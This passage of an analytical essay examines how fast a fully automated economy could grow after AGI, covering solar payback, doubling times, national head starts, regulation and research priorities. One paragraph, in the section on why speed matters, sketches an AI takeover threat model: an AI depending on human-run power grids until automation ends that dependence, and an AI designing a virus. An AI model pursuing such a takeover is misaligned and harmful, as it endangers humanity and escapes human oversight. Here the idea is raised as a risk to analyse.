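Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that there is enough oil to double the world's stock of buildings and machines, but not to multiply it by five. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning so much of them would badly damage the climate. An economy running on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at costs projected for 2030, would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, and one running on nuclear power at 0.50. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

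The switch to solar makes energy payback time important. This is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A reader of the essay cited estimates of one to four years for solar panels and about half a year for a wind turbine, and argued that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than the payback time of its panels. Payback time does limit growth, but slightly less than the reader thought, because new panels can start powering the production of more panels straight away. A payback time of one year therefore allows a doubling in about eight months.

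In the fourth post, Binder finds that this objection holds for current technology. If the economy ran on solar power, electricity generation would take 1.6 years to pay for itself and could double no faster than about every 13 months. The whole economy would double about every 17 months.

But much of a solar panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder sketches a minimal system of very thin panels, cables and batteries, designed to last only one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it. After accounting for the energy needed to build the factories, and for delays in construction and transport, Binder puts the shortest possible doubling time at between roughly ten days and a month.

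This is a better argument for doubling times of weeks than the essay's comparison with flies and rats, because it adds up the energy needed for real materials. It still depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The reader who raised the payback problem also pointed out that a panel has to survive storms. The calculation covers only energy, and Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips may be harder to multiply so quickly because they need longer supply chains.

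Chips are the least settled of these problems. A reader of the series thought advanced chip factories might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that more investment in them could make up for long delays. But Binder admitted that grouping chips with other products in the transition model might hide the problem.

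The reply also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. The estimate Binder uses for the brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Binder tested costs ten times higher, but accepts that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, at least until AI became more efficient.

### Demand, stubborn tasks and regulation

Another reader asked who would buy all these products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. One answer was that automated factories can supply each other even if consumers don't want more. Rival states in an arms race, for example, might expand them without limit. Binder's essay adds that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings of output. Growth beyond that would need another motive,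 such as competition between states or firms, or new products that people want.

Tasks that machines cannot do are a more serious obstacle. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone doing the other 19 could move to that one. Binder expects that someone would have automated the last task by then. The twentyfold figure depends on displaced workers being able to learn the remaining task and willing to do it, and the claim that it would be automated in time is a guess about future technology.

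The economists Jones and Tonetti are more cautious. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do are "weak links" that hold back the whole economy. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder counts physical goods and says it does not matter whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters, while a general model of economic growth has to include such services. But weak links could also exist inside factories and mines, and there the two views conflict. Binder's twentyfold growth would take more than four doublings, and the conflict is over whether machines could take over the last industrial tasks within that time.

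Governments could also slow or forbid the expansion. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but thinks a complete stop is unlikely, because robot factories could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed them would gain a large economic and military advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's ban would stop the expansion elsewhere, but a weaker reason to expect growth near the maximum, since every country could allow robots and still limit mines, power plants and construction.

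### What is possible and what is likely

The commentator Vasco Grilo has pointed out that models of this kind show what is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. This is true of all of Binder's calculations, because the growth rates apply only once machines can do all the work that production needs.

Most economists expect much less growth. In a widely cited analysis, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. Binder replies that such forecasts "deny the premise" because they assume that AI will stay close to its 2023 abilities, and that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. This is a fair reply to Acemoglu but a weaker one to Jones and Tonetti, who let automation spread through the economy and still find that growth speeds up only slowly.

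Binder's models also leave the starting date open. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and considers a few years of slow adoption minor next to that uncertainty.

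## Is the subject neglected, and what could research on it change?

Davidson and Hadshar think the speed of the industrial explosion matters a great deal, and they write on LessWrong that its dynamics have had "remarkably little attention". They do not compare the value of studying it with that of other research. Even if they are right on both points, other research could be more valuable, because people may neglect an important subject when nobody can make progress on it or when the answer would not change what anyone does.

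### Why the speed matters

Davidson and Hadshar give four reasons why the industrial explosion matters. Some technologies need a lot of physical infrastructure for experiments, so they may not advance faster until industry grows. A country ahead in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military lead. AI systems might be able to overthrow humanity sooner. More industry would also supply AI with more energy and chips, which would speed up the intelligence explosion.

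The reasons about experiments and chips are weaker if AI advances very far through better software alone, since much smarter AI may learn more from existing equipment.

The worry about takeover is that many of the ways AI could seize power involve new physical infrastructure under its control. An AI system that got rid of people today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations and repair the grid. Full automation would end that dependence, and a faster industrial explosion would end it sooner. Even before then, an AI system could do enormous damage without robots, for example by designing a virus.

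Speed would also have benefits, which delay would postpone. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap physical labour to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease, and to give everyone the comfort that only the very rich have now.

A LessWrong reader raised a fifth worry, damage to nature. They argued that one reason climate change is not much worse is that most people cannot afford to pollute more, and that abundance would remove this limit. Charging for the damage would be cheap in such a rich world, but the reader doubted that governments would do it, given their record on carbon. They suggested treaties to limit how much nature each country may turn into goods.

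### What a head start is worth

Military power still depends on industry, as Binder points out, and war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to learn how fast factories could switch to making arms. An automated economy would need no workers to build weapons and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could have more firepower than a much larger one.

If two otherwise equal economies both double their output every year, the one with a two-year head start produces four times as much as the other. In general, the ratio of their outputs is 2^(head start / doubling time). The table shows how this ratio changes with the doubling time.

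| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month head start | Leader's advantage with a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.07 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |

Binder's fourfold figure is right for economies already growing at full speed, but it is too high for the early years. In Binder's transition model, the leader finishes its first doubling after about 4.3 years, when it has roughly one and a half times the output of a rival two years behind. After the second doubling, it has a little under twice the rival's output. The military gap could open faster, because output of machinery would double within months.

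If growth keeps accelerating, a lead also widens by itself. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, a country two years ahead has 4 times its rival's output after three years, 11 times after four and a half, and 45 times after five and a quarter.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) argues that accelerating growth might let one country dominate the world economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Davidson points out that a country could get one without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm, by growing until every other economy was tiny by comparison.

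A country that produced more than half of the world's output could refuse to trade with the rest and still outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly produce that much, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States already produces around a quarter, so it would only have to double its share. But Britain's lead shrank as other countries copied its machines, and Davidson accepts that the spread of technology could make it hard for a leading country to trade and still stay ahead.

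A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected technology to spread much less this time, because once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to get a job in the laboratory. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because a small country that was visibly pulling ahead would give the others a strong reason to do both.

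The main question in the discussion was what happens after the software phase. If AI progress slows down, a country such as Germany would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry then took many years to grow, Germany would have time to catch up. A supporter of the faster view agreed that this could happen, but expected events to go differently.

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. An economy growing at a little over 2% a year takes about 30 years to double, which may be where the number comes from. Thirty years seems much too high for countries that share technology. The American economy is several times the size of Britain's, but American weapons are not several decades ahead. The figure is more plausible if the leader's extra output comes from inventions it keeps to itself.

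### Which governments would gain?

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance first. In Binder's transition model, saving more and building faster shorten the first doubling from 6.7 years to 4.3, which suggests that they could. A government that can hold down consumption and override objections to new factories might gain more than two years, enough to cancel a sizeable lead in AI. China also starts with more than two fifths of the world's industrial robots.

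But central planners have often wasted much of what they invested. A listener to the podcast thought AI could take over much of the calculation that markets do, but would find it harder to learn what people want, which prices help to reveal. Knowing what people want matters less while factories mostly supply other factories, so planners might do well in the early years and worse later.

An American lead in space might offset a Chinese lead on Earth. Davidson discusses this with the researcher Avi Parrack in a November 2026 podcast episode, posted in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and the first country to build industry in space could claim scarce orbital slots and use material already there instead of launching it from Earth. But industry in space would start from almost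 nothing, so it would need many doublings to match industry on Earth.

Automation could also change how governments treat their people. Binder argues that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. Rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and often do. In Binder's words, "Full automation could make every state a petrostate." Davidson similarly told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the industrial revolution helped democracy because a country gained from having an educated and free population, and that AI could reverse that.

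This danger is plausible but not certain. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. So it would matter a lot what rights people had, and what claims on the new wealth, before the robots arrived.

### How little attention has it had?

According to the notes to the January podcast, the industrial explosion gets "~1% of the attention of the intelligence explosion". The figure appears in a question, with no count of papers, researchers or money, so it looks like an impression rather than a measurement. The result of a real count would depend heavily on what it included.

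The idea is old. A NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory from the early 1980s includes rough calculations of the energy such machines would need, though it largely leaves out how they would make electronics. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which machines take over human jobs, and found that growth could become ten or more times faster. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed in 2023 how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy, and returned to doubling times a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. In March 2025, two months before the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) were already using the name "industrial explosion" and gave the subject its own section in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

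Work has picked up since. Besides Davidson's piece on outgrowing the world and Binder's series, the economist Phil Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies on Forethought's *ForeCast* in March 2026, and Binder appeared in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* in July. Nearly all of this comes from Forethought or from people who talk to it regularly. "Remarkably little attention" fairly described the amount of detailed work in May 2025, and it is still nearly accurate. The small number of people is also a problem, because researchers who comment on each other's drafts can easily share a mistake.

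The political side has had more attention under other names. The computer scientist David Duvenaud works on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people lose influence as AI takes over their work. An interview post by Robert Wiblin quotes Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy, who owned land and had connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the industrial revolution. Economists such as Jones and Tonetti also study automation and growth without using the term "industrial explosion". The neglected question is the narrower one of how fast factories could copy themselves and what would hold them back.

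Other subjects are neglected too. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that there is essentially no vision of what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Some of the same few researchers could work on that question instead, so neglect alone doesn't make the industrial explosion the top priority.

### Would more research help?

Some people think the important outcomes will be settled before factories matter. In a LessWrong discussion about whether rainforests would survive, one commenter replied that after superhuman AI, both rainforests and humans would survive only if the AI liked them. Another expected software alone to produce a very strong superintelligence that had little use for ordinary industry. If they are right, researchers should work on making AI safe before they study factories.

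But even an obedient AI leaves a lot undecided. The reader who raised the question answered that, if AI does what humans intend, the forests will survive only if people prefer them to mansions and yachts, and that competition between states might leave little room for restraint. The software phase may also be less decisive than the objection assumes. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower increased enormously, but it was one of many changes.

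Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop speeds up by itself, which is a reason to study what happens if it doesn't. But that estimate doesn't justify giving both subjects equal effort, because work on making AI safe is useful in either case.

A different argument for waiting is that AI may soon do this research better and more cheaply. None of the essay's critics seems to press it, but it deserves an answer because much of the work is calculation with public data, and Binder already uses AI in this research. The best reply is that advice can arrive too late to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast progress to force a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. An AI system might build a better growth model in a day, but governments need longer than that to negotiate and ratify a treaty. This favours early work on anything that takes years to set up, and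 leaves finer estimates of the growth rate for later.

The estimates may also be too uncertain to guide anyone. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, doubts that we can learn much from Binder's models about what is likely to happen. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called some of Davidson and Hadshar's claims "super unlikely" and asked whether they would bet on them. More modelling of a fully automated economy would not answer these critics, because they doubt that there will be one.

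Research on the subject has already made the conditional estimates more useful, though. For example, Binder's transition model reduces the early advantage of a two-year lead between equal countries from a factor of four to about 1.5.

### Decisions that depend on the speed

A country ahead in AI has to decide how far to rely on that lead. If industry takes five years to double, starting the expansion six months earlier gives a country about 7% more output, and an AI leader with few factories would need to build them or find allies who have them. If industry soon doubles every three months, the same head start gives it four times the output, and rivals would have good reason to act before the gap opened.

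The speed also affects when countries would have to agree on limits. Binder thinks restraint would be unstable, because even a joint ban by the United States and China would have to cover every other country able to build or import the robots. Negotiators could respond to what they saw if doublings took years, but they would need rules and inspectors in place before full automation if doublings took months. Parrack and Davidson suggest that the prospect of competition in space could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens.

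Governments face a similar choice at home. If Binder is right that automation weakens citizens' influence over the state, citizens would do better to secure a share of the new wealth while their work still gives them bargaining power. They would have several years to do this after robots start to spread if the expansion is slow, but might have almost no time if it is fast.
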